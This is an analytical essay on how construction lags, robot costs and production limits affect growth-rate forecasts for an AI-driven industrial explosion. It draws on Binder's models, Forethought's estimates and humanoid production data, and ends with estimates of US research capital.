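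The equation becomes easier to read in terms of doubling times. If T0 is the doubling time without a lag and T the doubling time with one, then:

T = T0 × 2^(L ÷ T)

Dividing the lag, L, by the resulting doubling time, T, gives the number of doublings that fit into the lag. Each one makes the doubling time twice as long. Lengthening the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.75 years therefore takes a lag of 1.75 years, which is long enough for one doubling. Lengthening it to 3.5 years takes a lag of seven years, enough for two doublings of 3.5 years each. Lengthening it to seven years, eight times the original, takes a lag of 21 years, enough for three doublings.

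An economy can also double in less time than it takes to build a factory, because the factories that open this year were started years ago. With a five-year construction lag, it doubles every 2.9 years. This requires many factories to be under construction at once. Ignoring wear, the economy with a two-year lag has about 110 factories under construction for every 100 in operation, and the one with a five-year lag has about 230.

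A lag also reduces how much better machines speed up growth. If engineers double the productivity of capital, raising g0 from 0.79 to 1.58, growth also doubles if there is no lag. It rises by 65% with a lag of six months, 44% with two years, and 34% with five years. In Part 3, Binder explains that when the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, productivity determines growth and the lag hardly matters. When the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, growth depends mainly on the lag and rises only with the logarithm of productivity. Forethought's rule that making robots twice as easy to build doubles how fast they multiply therefore holds only if factories for them open almost immediately.

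Faster construction raises growth more when machines are more productive. Cutting the construction lag from a year to six months raises growth by 21% if g0 is 0.79, and by 30% if it is 1.58.

The one-sector equation makes two simplifications whose effects nearly cancel. First, it assumes that replacements for worn-out machines arrive instantly, as Part 1 of Binder's series does, while Part 3 delays them too. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, delaying the replacements lengthens the doubling time at a two-year lag by about two months. Second, it counts some of the waiting twice, because the prices in government statistics already include interest on money tied up during construction. At 5% interest, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. Removing the double count shortens the doubling time by a little over a month.

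### Effective lag

The L in the equation is the effective lag, the average time for which a unit of capital sits unused. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets it at roughly half the construction time, because builders spread their spending over the whole project. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials sit unused for six months and the last for hardly any time, so the average is about three months.

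Treating the lag as half the construction time works well for short projects but slightly understates the lag for long ones, because in a fast-growing economy the growth lost while materials sit unused rises more than proportionally with the wait. At a growth rate of 0.59 and with spending spread evenly, a six-month project has an effective lag of just over three months. The effective lag is 1.1 years, rather than 1, for a two-year project and 3.1 years, rather than 2.5, for a five-year project.

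The halving applies only while builders are still adding parts. If a building takes a year to construct and technicians then spend six months testing the equipment, all of its capital sits idle for those six months. The effective lag is then six months for construction plus six for testing, or a full year. Planning and permits that come before any spending tie up almost no capital, so they barely affect the effective lag, even if they take years.

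Binder leaves out order backlogs for a similar reason. Buyers of aircraft, turbines and transformers may wait several years for delivery, but they spend most of that time in a queue. In Part 3 he counts only the time needed to make and install the equipment. This is reasonable on a steady growth path, since an economy with the right proportions has enough turbine factories to keep the queue short. In the first years of a takeoff, however, new buyers still have to wait for the backlog to clear.

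### Separate lags for buildings and equipment

Binder's full calculation gives structures and equipment separate lags. Construction makes up about 49% by value of the capital that his 398 sectors need, and machines and other goods make up the rest. He multiplies each category's capital requirement by e^(gL), where g is the growth rate and L is the category's lag, and then recalculates the growth rate. Since the factor depends on the growth rate, he repeats the two steps until the result stops changing.

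*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the following growth rates per year, with plants running around the clock and robots and computing at their expected cost:

| Effective lag for equipment | Structures: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years (about 5 weeks) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
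| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The one-sector equation comes close to these results when the two lags are equal. With both lags at six months, it gives 0.59, compared with 0.58 in Binder's table.

Equipment delays slow growth at least as much as building delays. A six-month wait for machines alone lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.64, while the same wait for buildings lowers it to 0.68. Finishing a factory's shell quickly helps little if the machines arrive six months later.

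Binder thinks average equipment lags of several weeks to months are realistic. Standard machinery takes weeks to arrive, although specialised items can take more than a year. He puts current best practice for building a large industrial facility at about six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory, which took 168 days. He expects that robot crews working day and night, with AI planning the deliveries, could plausibly cut construction to three to six months.

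His headline growth rate of 0.59 does not rely on that improvement. It uses average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which by his rule corresponds to a one-year build for structures. The rate is lower than the 0.66 in his table for nearly the same lags because it includes the higher cost of mining. It matches the one-sector result for a six-month lag only by coincidence. The lags alone lengthen the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a little over a year.

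Longer lags still don't change the result much. If buildings took two years to construct (an effective lag of one year) and equipment had a lag of six months, growth would be 0.54 per year and the economy would double in 1.3 years. In his August 2026 article, Binder writes that the economy would still double in well under two years with construction delays included. In the one-sector model, this holds as long as the effective lag is well below 2.4 years, which means an average construction time well below five years.

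That margin depends on the growth rate before delays. With Binder's correction for mining, which lowers g0 to 0.70, the doubling time reaches two years at an effective lag of two years. In the economy powered by solar and batteries, where g0 is 0.45, it reaches two years at an effective lag of only nine months, which corresponds to a construction time of 18 months. Today's ordinary construction times would be long enough to eliminate the margin.

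Part 3 replaces the two lags with one for each type of good and another for the industry that receives it. The second lag is meant for industries such as semiconductors, where a finished plant needs a long period of adjustment before it works properly. Part 3 also adds delays for materials in transit or in production. It allows no time for regulation and assumes that all builders match the fastest construction times yet demonstrated. Even then, some steps have a physical minimum time, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and chip factories need time to raise the share of chips that work.

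The result is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 for the two-lag version. (Part 1's table gives 0.66 for the same lags, and Part 3 does not explain the difference.) The two results are close, so the average is not very sensitive to how finely Binder divides up the lags. Their closeness is weaker evidence on whether builders could match the records. A company that builds one favoured factory in 168 days can draw on the best contractors and suppliers in the country, but an economy that doubles every year would need to repeat that feat on almost every site, with construction taking up a fifth of its output.

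### Construction times assumed in other models

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought discuss construction time but don't include it in an equation. They consider a humanoid robot that earns back its own cost in five months. They argue that the number of robots could double that quickly only if new factories opened within weeks, compared with one to two years today. They describe this as a 50-fold speed-up, which would be very expensive and would probably need significant technological progress. They expect only small penalties if the number of robots doubles every two years.

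The lag equation gives a milder requirement. Without any lag, the number of robots would double every three and a half months if owners immediately reinvested what such robots earned. A lag of 2.6 months would lengthen the doubling time to five months. That lag corresponds to a construction time of a little over five months, about as long as Tesla needed to build its Shanghai factory. Davidson and Hadshar's requirement is stricter because they seem to assume that a factory must open within the time the stock of robots takes to double, whereas on a steady growth path enough factories are already under construction.

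With today's construction times, though, a five-month doubling would still not be achievable. If factories took 18 months to build, doubling that fast would require capital to earn back its cost in about two months instead of five. That cost also has to include the factories themselves, and Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a separate reason for slower growth.

In their other estimate, based on the capital of US manufacturers, they call slow construction a small factor because very ambitious factories open in less than a year. An 18-month construction time would lengthen the doubling time from 1.4 years (with instant factories and no wear) to 1.9, an increase of about a third.

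| Model | Construction time | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment argument of Davidson (2021) and of Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | None | New capital works at once |
| *GATE* | 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory | Fast expansion costs more, but nobody has to wait |
| Forethought's robot estimates | 1 to 2 years now, under a year for very ambitious factories | A judgement about extra cost, with no lag in the equations |
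| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 1 | Effective lags of 6 months for structures and 1 month for equipment | Lowers steady growth from 0.70 to 0.59 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 2 | Lags of 6 months for construction and about 5 weeks for equipment | Delays each investment, starting with no projects under way |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 3 | Fastest demonstrated times for each sector, no time for permits | Gives steady growth of 0.68, without the mining correction |

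In Part 1, the lag depends on the type of good and not on who uses it, so a building takes the same time to construct whether it houses a chemical plant or an electronics plant. By the same rule, a laboratory with an elaborate ventilation system would take as long to build as a warehouse. Building records could show whether laboratories take longer to build than factories.

### Laboratories that industry can do without

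Taking longer to build factories that make machines lowers the growth rate, because those factories are part of the self-reproducing loop. But if industry needs nothing from the laboratories it builds, delays in building them don't affect that rate. For example, steelworks and robot factories would multiply at the same pace even if a telescope for studying distant galaxies took longer to build.

The number of laboratories then also grows at the same rate as before, provided they receive a constant share of new capital, but it lags behind. If construction takes two extra years after the money has been spent, the laboratories operating today are those that would otherwise have been operating two years ago. Their number is lower by a factor of e^(gL), where g is the growth rate and L is now the extra delay. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a two-year delay reduces experimental capacity to about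 31% of what it would have been.

| Extra delay | Capacity left if the economy grows 3% a year | 30% a year | 80% a year (continuous rate 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99% | 88% | 74% |
| 1 year | 97% | 77% | 55% |
| 2 years | 94% | 59% | 31% |
| 5 years | 86% | 27% | 5% |

A research organisation hardly notices this effect in today's economy, which grows at about 3% a year. If the economy grows by 80% a year, a laboratory that opens five years late does so when there is 19 times as much industry as on its planned opening date, so it makes up a correspondingly smaller share of the total.

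The same two-year delay eventually reduces capacity more when it occurs inside the loop. In the one-sector model with g0 = 0.79, lengthening the lag from six months to two and a half years lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.34. Compared with an economy that starts at the same size and keeps the shorter lag, industry has 29% as much capital after five years, 8% after ten and less than 1% after twenty. Laboratories outside the loop would stay at 31% throughout.

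If laboratories are the scarce input in research and λ = 0.75, having 31% as many of them slows research to about 42% of the speed it would otherwise have. Technology eventually returns to its former growth rate, but it reaches each level two years later.

A government could compensate for the delay by giving laboratories 3.3 times as large a share of new machines, but that would slow industry.

### Laboratories that industry needs

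The economy in Binder's model grows by copying existing technology, so slow laboratories cannot limit its growth. In his August 2026 article, Binder gives the same answer to the objection that new ideas are getting harder to find.

Laboratories do belong to the loop if growth depends on new technology. That could be the case before the loop begins, if engineers still need to test robots that can replace a technician, or later, if industry runs short of oil or the most advanced chips and has to develop substitutes. It is also the case in any forecast that includes faster growth from better methods, as Forethought's learning curves do. The loop then includes laboratories that test new furnace linings or cheaper electric motors, but not those that study galaxies.

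Forethought's note lists several reasons why the speed of an industrial explosion matters. One is that some kinds of technological progress may accelerate only after the explosion has begun, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments. Industry and research could then each delay the other.

A delay would change the earlier example of accelerating robots, in which the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. Suppose that each improvement requires new laboratories, which industry starts to build after each set of three doublings and which deliver the improvement two years later. Industry completes its first three doublings in three years but has to use the old methods until the end of year five. The growth rate then doubles, and after six years there are 128 times as many robots as at the start.

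| Period | Time per doubling | Number of robots at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start to year 5 | 12 months | 32 times |
| Year 5 to year 7.5 | 6 months | 1,024 times |
| Year 7.5 to year 9 | 3 months | about 65,000 times |

Growth still accelerates, but it no longer reaches infinity on any date, because each improvement comes two years after the growth that made it possible. The example keeps this delay constant. If better robots also built laboratories faster, growth would accelerate more, up to the point where the experiments themselves took most of the time.

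Delays in laboratories cannot push growth below the rate that industry can reach with existing methods, as long as those methods keep working. If Binder's figure of 0.59 for that rate is right, delays would not affect a forecast of growth at 0.59, but they could affect a forecast of doubling every month, which would need new technology. If resources run short faster than Binder expects, industry will need research just to maintain its growth rate.

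### The first new laboratory

All these growth rates describe an economy that has already been growing steadily for some time, with a full set of projects under construction. At the start of a takeoff, most of those projects don't exist. With a two-year lag, projects to expand capacity amount to about 6% of the capital in use in an economy that grows by 3% a year, while steady growth with g0 = 0.79 requires 111%.

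Suppose the one-sector economy starts with no projects under way, has a two-year lag, and puts everything it produces into new capital from the first day. No new capital comes into service for two years, and the capital stock takes 3.3 years to double, compared with 1.9 years in the steady-growth table. The second doubling takes just under two years. The steady-growth calculation is accurate from about the second doubling onwards, but it leaves out the initial wait. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy with no investment projects already under way, and an average lag of less than half a year delays the first doubling of electricity and other utilities by more than a year.

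Using half the construction time as the lag understates the wait for the first facility. A laboratory that takes two years to build may have an effective lag of one year, but nobody can run an experiment in it until the two years are over. The time spent getting permits, finding a suitable site and waiting for equipment also counts in full, although it ties up hardly any capital. If the first experiment is a one-year drug trial, its result arrives at least three years after the decision to build.

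A delay before laboratories start to multiply can greatly reduce the progress made in a decade. With unlimited AI thinking, an elasticity of 0.5 between thinking and laboratories, and laboratories that double every year from the start, ten years would produce about 97 years of progress at the normal rate. If the number of laboratories stays constant for two years before doubling annually, the total falls to 66 years, and if it stays constant for five, to 30. With an elasticity of 0.8, a two-year delay reduces the total from 148 years to 114.

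## How much do robot costs change the result?

An automated economy needs a machine for every job that a person now does, from pouring concrete to loading samples into a centrifuge. If those machines were expensive, buying them could slow growth just as long construction times do. Forethought and Binder both express the cost as a payback time, which is how long a robot must work before the value of its work equals its price:

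payback time = price of the robot ÷ value of its work per year

### Two payback calculations

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought imagine humanoid robots that cost as much as today's but do every physical task as well as a person. Binder imagines robots made by a mature industry like car manufacturing.

| | Forethought | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of the worker replaced | $40,000 a year | $30 an hour |
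| Robot's working time | 3 times a worker's | 8,760 hours a year, about 4.4 times a worker's |
| Output per hour | Twice the average worker's | Same as a worker's |
| Value of the robot's work | $240,000 a year | About $260,000 a year |
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks |

The difference in robot price explains nearly all of the gap. The two estimates of what a year's work is worth are close only because Forethought assumes higher productivity, which happens to offset Binder's higher wage and longer hours. Without the extra productivity, Forethought's robot would need ten months.

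Drives & Controls reports that Goldman Sachs analysts put manufacturing costs at $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, a range that includes Forethought's $100,000. The range is old, since Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) dates the bank's forecast to January 2024. Binder guesses that mass-produced robots would cost $30,000, because their parts are similar to a car's. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he calls a cost below $100,000 plausible, and at $100,000 his payback time would be four and a half months, close to Forethought's.

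Neither payback time includes the computers that control the robot. Binder estimates elsewhere in the series that a $425,000 share of a data centre could replace about 130 workers. A robot that does the work of four people would then need about $13,000 of computing equipment, which lengthens his payback time from six weeks to between eight and nine.

### From payback to doubling

With a six-week payback, the number of robots would double every four weeks if owners spent everything the robots earned on more robots and factories could supply them at once. Binder's input-output calculation, with the same $30,000 robot, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years at current utilisation, about 15 times as long. It is longer because the whole economy, including the factories that build robots, has to grow as the number of robots grows.

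The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory. A manufacturer that uses its buildings and machines for ten years adds a tenth of their cost to the price of each year's robots. But to double production within a year, investors must pay for a complete second factory that year. Forethought therefore multiplies the factory's share of the price by the factory's lifetime divided by the doubling time.

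Suppose the factory accounts for $20,000 of a robot's $100,000 cost. If the number of robots doubles every year, the factory's share rises tenfold to $200,000, the robot costs $280,000, and payback takes 14 months, which is too slow for annual doubling. Payback time equals doubling time at about 13 months. If Binder's $30,000 robot has the same cost proportions, the two are equal at a little over six months. A robot that costs less than a third as much multiplies only about twice as fast, because faster doubling raises the factory cost per robot.

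Davidson and Hadshar conclude that including factory costs, and assuming fast construction, would raise the figure from five months to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human office work and engineering that the price now includes. They give this method less weight than their estimate based on the capital of US manufacturers.

Payback times also depend on robots earning today's wages. If competition between robots drove the price of labour down to 8% of today's wages, as Binder estimates in Part 3 of his series, his robot would earn about $21,000 a year and take 17 months to pay for itself. The six-week payback applies to the first investors, and it shows how strong the incentive to start would be.

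### Why the price of robots barely moves Binder's growth rate

To test how much the cost of replacing workers matters, Binder repeated his growth calculation with robots and computing both ten times as expensive. The last row gives the result at current utilisation, before corrections for mining and construction delays:

| Cost of robots and computing | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
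| Nothing | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Central estimate | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Ten times the central estimate | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

Robot costs matter little at the central estimate because robots are cheap compared with the equipment they operate. If labour accounts for about half of the value that US manufacturers add, Binder's ratios imply that robots and computing worth at most $200 billion could replace that labour. This is less than 4% of the value of the manufacturers' existing capital. In the fastest-growing economy he models, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output, far less than machinery or construction.

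A simple rule fits all three growth rates. One divided by the growth rate is the time that capital needs to produce its own value in additional capital. That time is 1.64 years with free labour. Robots and computing add 0.15 years at the central estimate and 1.39 years at ten times the cost, so the addition grows almost in proportion to their price:

1 ÷ growth rate ≈ 1.64 + 0.14 × (cost relative to the central estimate)

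At the central cost estimate, robots and computing account for only 8% of the total time, so making them cheaper would barely speed up growth. At ten times that cost they account for 46%, and further increases would slow growth almost in proportion. By this rule, a cost one hundred times the central estimate would lengthen the doubling time to about 11 years.

A tenfold increase in robot costs lowers the growth rate by about 40% in the table in Binder's August 2026 article, although he writes that the effect would not be significant. The economy would still double far faster than today's, but after ten years of steady growth it would be 27 times its initial size instead of 270 times.

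A tenfold change may also be too narrow a test for computing costs. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing power could match a human brain, and Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. But AI already does many narrow tasks with much less computing power than a brain-sized system would need, and the cost of a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Humanoids are also probably not the cheapest machines for most jobs. Binder points out that a delivery company would buy a self-driving van rather than a humanoid robot to drive an ordinary one.

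### Slow, fragile and dependent robots

Both payback calculations use robots that work at least as fast as people and need no help. The next table shows results for robots that are slower than people or need help, keeping each calculation's wages, working hours and robot price. Helpers earn the same hourly wage as the workers the robots replace.

| Robot | Payback, Forethought's figures | Payback, Binder's figures |
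|---|---|---|
| As originally assumed | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Works at a quarter of an average worker's speed | 3.3 years | 5.5 months |
| Same, and needs a person for 6 minutes of every hour | 5.6 years | 9 months |
| Same, but needs a person for 15 minutes of every hour | Never | Never |

If robots last only two years, the slow robot in Forethought's column wears out before it pays for itself. In Binder's column, the slow robot that needs six minutes of help still earns back more than twice its price. Under the original assumptions, the owner recovers the price in weeks or months, so a two-year life makes little difference.

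Slower robots reduce the growth of the whole economy only modestly. Four robots working at a quarter of human speed do the work of one at human speed, so slowness has about the same effect as a fourfold increase in robot costs. By the rule above, growth falls from 0.56 to about 0.45 a year, and the doubling time rises to a year and a half.

The need for human help is a much more serious limit, because factories cannot make more helpers. A robot working at a quarter of human speed takes four hours to do an hour of human work, and at six minutes of help per robot-hour, it needs 24 minutes of help. Even if every manual worker became a helper, robots could raise the amount of physical work only 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings, however cheap they were. If robots worked at full human speed, the limit would be tenfold. Growth could continue past these limits only if robots needed less help or people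 moved from other work.

### What humanoids cost today

The cheapest humanoids already sell for less than Binder's $30,000. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree advertises its G1 from $13,500. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree cut its humanoid prices from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months and still earned a gross margin of about 67% on the G1. Those figures imply a production cost of around $9,000.

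This robot could not do the work in either payback calculation. According to Unitree's specifications, it is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, and the basic version has no hand joints. Buyers who want a three-fingered hand need the research version, and MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 for that version in 2025. The battery lasts two hours, so the robot would need frequent charging or battery changes to work continuously. SemiAnalysis says Unitree's humanoids have had a reputation for being less than fully reliable and of little use outside entertainment and research.

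Tesla plans to eventually sell its full-size robot, Optimus, for less than $20,000. It started production in Fremont, California, in October 2026 but has published neither a sale price nor the number built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla executives told investors production costs were heading towards those of the company's Cybercab car. They also described the hands as the hardest part of the design. So nobody has yet shown that a robot with useful hands and a long working life can sell for $30,000.

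### How many the world could build

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial robot arms, an established product, doubles only about every eight years. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* gives a higher figure for 2025, more than 20,000 humanoids, with only about 10% in real-world use.

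Production kept growing in 2026. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, or 43.1% of the world market according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. That implies worldwide shipments of about 22,500 in those six months. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

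Tesla plans to make robots in much larger numbers. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. Tesla's earlier targets are a reason for caution about this one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Tesla had planned to make 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. But the robots that left the Fremont line in October 2026 were the first it considered production quality.

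Denain and Rivière looked for the robot parts that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but there are far fewer precision reducers, the gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint to lower speed and increase force. The humanoid in their calculation needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. Tesla alone aims to make twice that many robots. More dexterous hands could require three or more times as many reducers per robot.

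This ceiling can rise, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually two years or more elsewhere, though converting a car plant can take less than a year. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and estimate how many humanoids the world could be making per year by the end of 2030:

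| Humanoids per year | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

If each robot did the work of four people, as in Binder's calculation, three million robots would add the equivalent of 12 million workers a year, compared with the billions of people who do physical work today. The estimate leaves out robots that help build robots and assumes ordinary human managers, so it describes the first few years better than the later ones. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI that can do all human cognitive work.

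During such a shortage, the price of a robot would depend on what buyers were willing to pay. A company that expects $260,000 of work a year from a robot has good reason to offer far more than $30,000. Manufacturers would then be the first to profit from cheap production, while a laboratory that wanted robot technicians would have to outbid factories for them.

### The assumption of capable control

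A low price helps only if the robot can do the job. Forethought and Binder both assume that AI can already control robots well, and Denain and Rivière start their scenario with a large leap in robot abilities. None of them uses robot costs to estimate when robots will gain these abilities.

Binder argues that AI able to do all remote work could also control robots, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He also points to remote-controlled machines, which have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and now perform surgery. Because simple hardware can do skilled work under human control, he thinks the missing part is intelligence.

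The history of remote control supports his view of what machines can do more than his view of what they would cost. Companies used remote control mainly where people could not go, so the machines did not have to match a worker's speed or survive years of round-the-clock use at a low price. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones, partly because data on physical work is expensive to collect. For this reason, Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its own robots practise tasks.

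According to a transcript from AllMind, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2026 that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He has an interest in belittling competitors, but he also says his own robot's AI, reliability and service life still need work. He doesn't expect to deliver the robot to other companies until around the end of 2027.

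If capable robot control arrives five years later than a modeller expects, the industrial explosion starts five years later but can still proceed at the same rate. With only partial control, robots might do most of a technician's work but need a person whenever something spills. They would still be worth buying, but the number of people available to help them would limit how many laboratories could use them.

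## How soon could laboratories multiply, starting from today's economy?

The maximum growth rate is calculated for an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, so it does not show how long today's economy would take to reach that mix. For a laboratory that needs new instruments within five years, the years before steady growth begins may matter more than the rate that follows.

### A simple model of the start

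Binder begins his study of this transition with a model of two parts, an existing economy and a new, fully automated sector. Investors put a fixed share f of GDP into the automated sector every year. The sector also reinvests everything it produces, so it grows on its own at the maximum self-reproduction rate, g. If K is its capital:

growth of K per year = g × K + f × GDP

If the sector starts from nothing and the existing economy stays the same size, its capital after t years is:

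K = (f × GDP ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. This takes capital worth k × GDP, where k is the ratio of capital to yearly output. Setting K equal to k × GDP and solving for t gives:

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ f)

Suppose GDP is $100 billion, the ratio k is 3 (a round figure for a rich country), and the growth rate g is 0.6. The new sector needs $300 billion of capital. Investors put in 1% of GDP, or $1 billion a year, so on their own they would take 300 years to pay for it. With self-reproduction, the sector reaches $300 billion in 8.7 years, and investors contribute less than $9 billion of that. Most of the growth comes late. After five years the sector has $32 billion of capital, about a tenth of what it needs.

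| Share of GDP invested each year (f) | Years to double output, g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Cutting investment from 1% to 0.1% of GDP adds only 3.8 years at g = 0.6, because the sector grows tenfold by itself in that time. With investment at 1% of GDP, halving g adds more than six years, because it slows growth in every year. Binder treats 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit on f, because that is what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing.

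The formula may overstate the wait by about a year, because k = 3 implies that each dollar of capital produces only 33 cents of goods a year. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents. But the formula also assumes that investors can buy the right machines from the first day. This is a much bigger simplification, and it probably makes the estimated wait too short.

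### Rebuilding industry sector by sector

Binder's second model drops that assumption. It divides the American economy of 2017 into 71 sectors, all managed by an imaginary planner. At every moment the planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its existing plants allow, and new capacity can be built only from the output left after industry has taken its materials, replaced worn-out capital and supplied consumers.

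Consumption and net exports stay at today's level in the basic version, and production methods don't change except that robots and AI replace workers. The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible at the end of the period, in the proportions that allow the fastest growth. The exact goal makes little difference over a long period. Even a planner who wanted only shoes would first build machine factories and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey also saves time by detouring to the motorway.

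Machinery and metal production double within months, since the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity and gas, are the slowest of the important sectors. They are already a large part of the economy, so other sectors can spare relatively little to expand them, and a power station needs a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Binder uses utility output to measure the size of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy.

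| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's level | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current utilisation | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency utilisation (around the clock) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures include the cost of robots and computing, which adds only about two months to the first doubling at current utilisation. At emergency utilisation, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the third takes 1.1 years, close to the one-year doubling time of an economy that already has the right proportions.

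The table ignores construction lags and lets the planner invest everything that consumers don't need. Adding lags and a limit on savings gives these times for the first doubling at emergency utilisation:

| Largest share of output that goes to investment | No lag | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
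| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, which puts the first doubling at about four years. A lag of one year delays it by about three years. A likely reason is that industry has to expand in rounds, and the lag applies to each round. Industry needs more machine factories before it can build more turbine plants, and more turbine plants before it can build many more power stations.

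Growth could be fast even with low savings. If people consumed 80% of output, roughly as they do now, energy output would double in under six years, assuming no lag. Above a savings rate of about 70%, saving more would not speed up growth, because the machine-building industries cannot expand any faster.

### What could make the transition slower or faster

The planner starts with a mature automated economy in which robots can do every job on the first day, all industries cooperate, and construction is already as fast as Binder expects it to become. Real investors would need time to change their plans, and robot crews would probably build their first factories more slowly than later ones. The growth rates used for the transition also don't account for poorer ores or the replacement of oil.

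Other assumptions in Binder's model make growth slower. The model starts with no projects under way, although companies may already have built many of the necessary factories by the time AI can do all human work. It also rules out better production methods.

Existing buildings and machines would not help much. Binder tested letting the planner take apart some of America's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets and reuse the parts. Even with perfect recovery, this saved at most a few months. Most of these assets are still in use, and houses are a poor source of parts for factories. However, there are so few laboratories that a small fraction of the country's offices could house a large number of new ones, though the offices would not supply the instruments.

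Laboratories are not a separate sector among the 71, and a planner who wants only growth with existing methods has no reason to build them. Estimating how fast they could multiply first requires knowing how many there are.

### How much research capital exists

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, an American government agency, surveys companies about their research. According to its report *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, these companies spent $38 billion in 2023 on land, buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets for research, including about $23 billion on equipment. This capital spending was equal to about 5% of the $722 billion they spent on research and development.

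NCSES does not give the value of the existing stock of business research capital, but depreciation allows a rough estimate. Companies recorded $26.6 billion of depreciation on research assets in 2023. If the stock loses a tenth of its value each year, it is worth about $270 billion. At a rate of 15% it would be worth $180 billion, and at 8%, $330 billion. Accountants usually calculate depreciation from the original purchase price, so replacing everything today would probably cost more than these estimates. Using the middle estimate, investment exceeded depreciation by about 4% of the stock. At that pace, the stock doubles about every 16 years.

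The figures also help show how much laboratories limit research when thinking is abundant. Salaries take about 70% of research spending, but most of the other 30% must go on materials, services and other running costs. Buildings and equipment account for only about 7% of the cost, even including a normal return on the money invested in them. If they alone were scarce and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, research effort could rise at most 14-fold, compared with 3.3-fold if the whole 30% were fixed. But a laboratory that runs more experiments also needs more chemicals, animals and spare parts, so the 3.3-fold limit applies unless their supply grows too.

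Gibbons's *Science and Engineering Research Space at Academic Institutions* reports that American universities had 240.2 million square feet of space for science and engineering research in the 2023 financial year. At an assumed replacement cost of $1,000 per square foot, this space would be worth $240 billion. Adding business research capital brings the total to about $500 billion. This leaves out government laboratories and university equipment, so the true figure could be considerably higher. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* puts research and development spending by all American organisations at $937 billion that year. The country's research buildings and equipment may therefore be worth little more than half of what it spends on research in one year.

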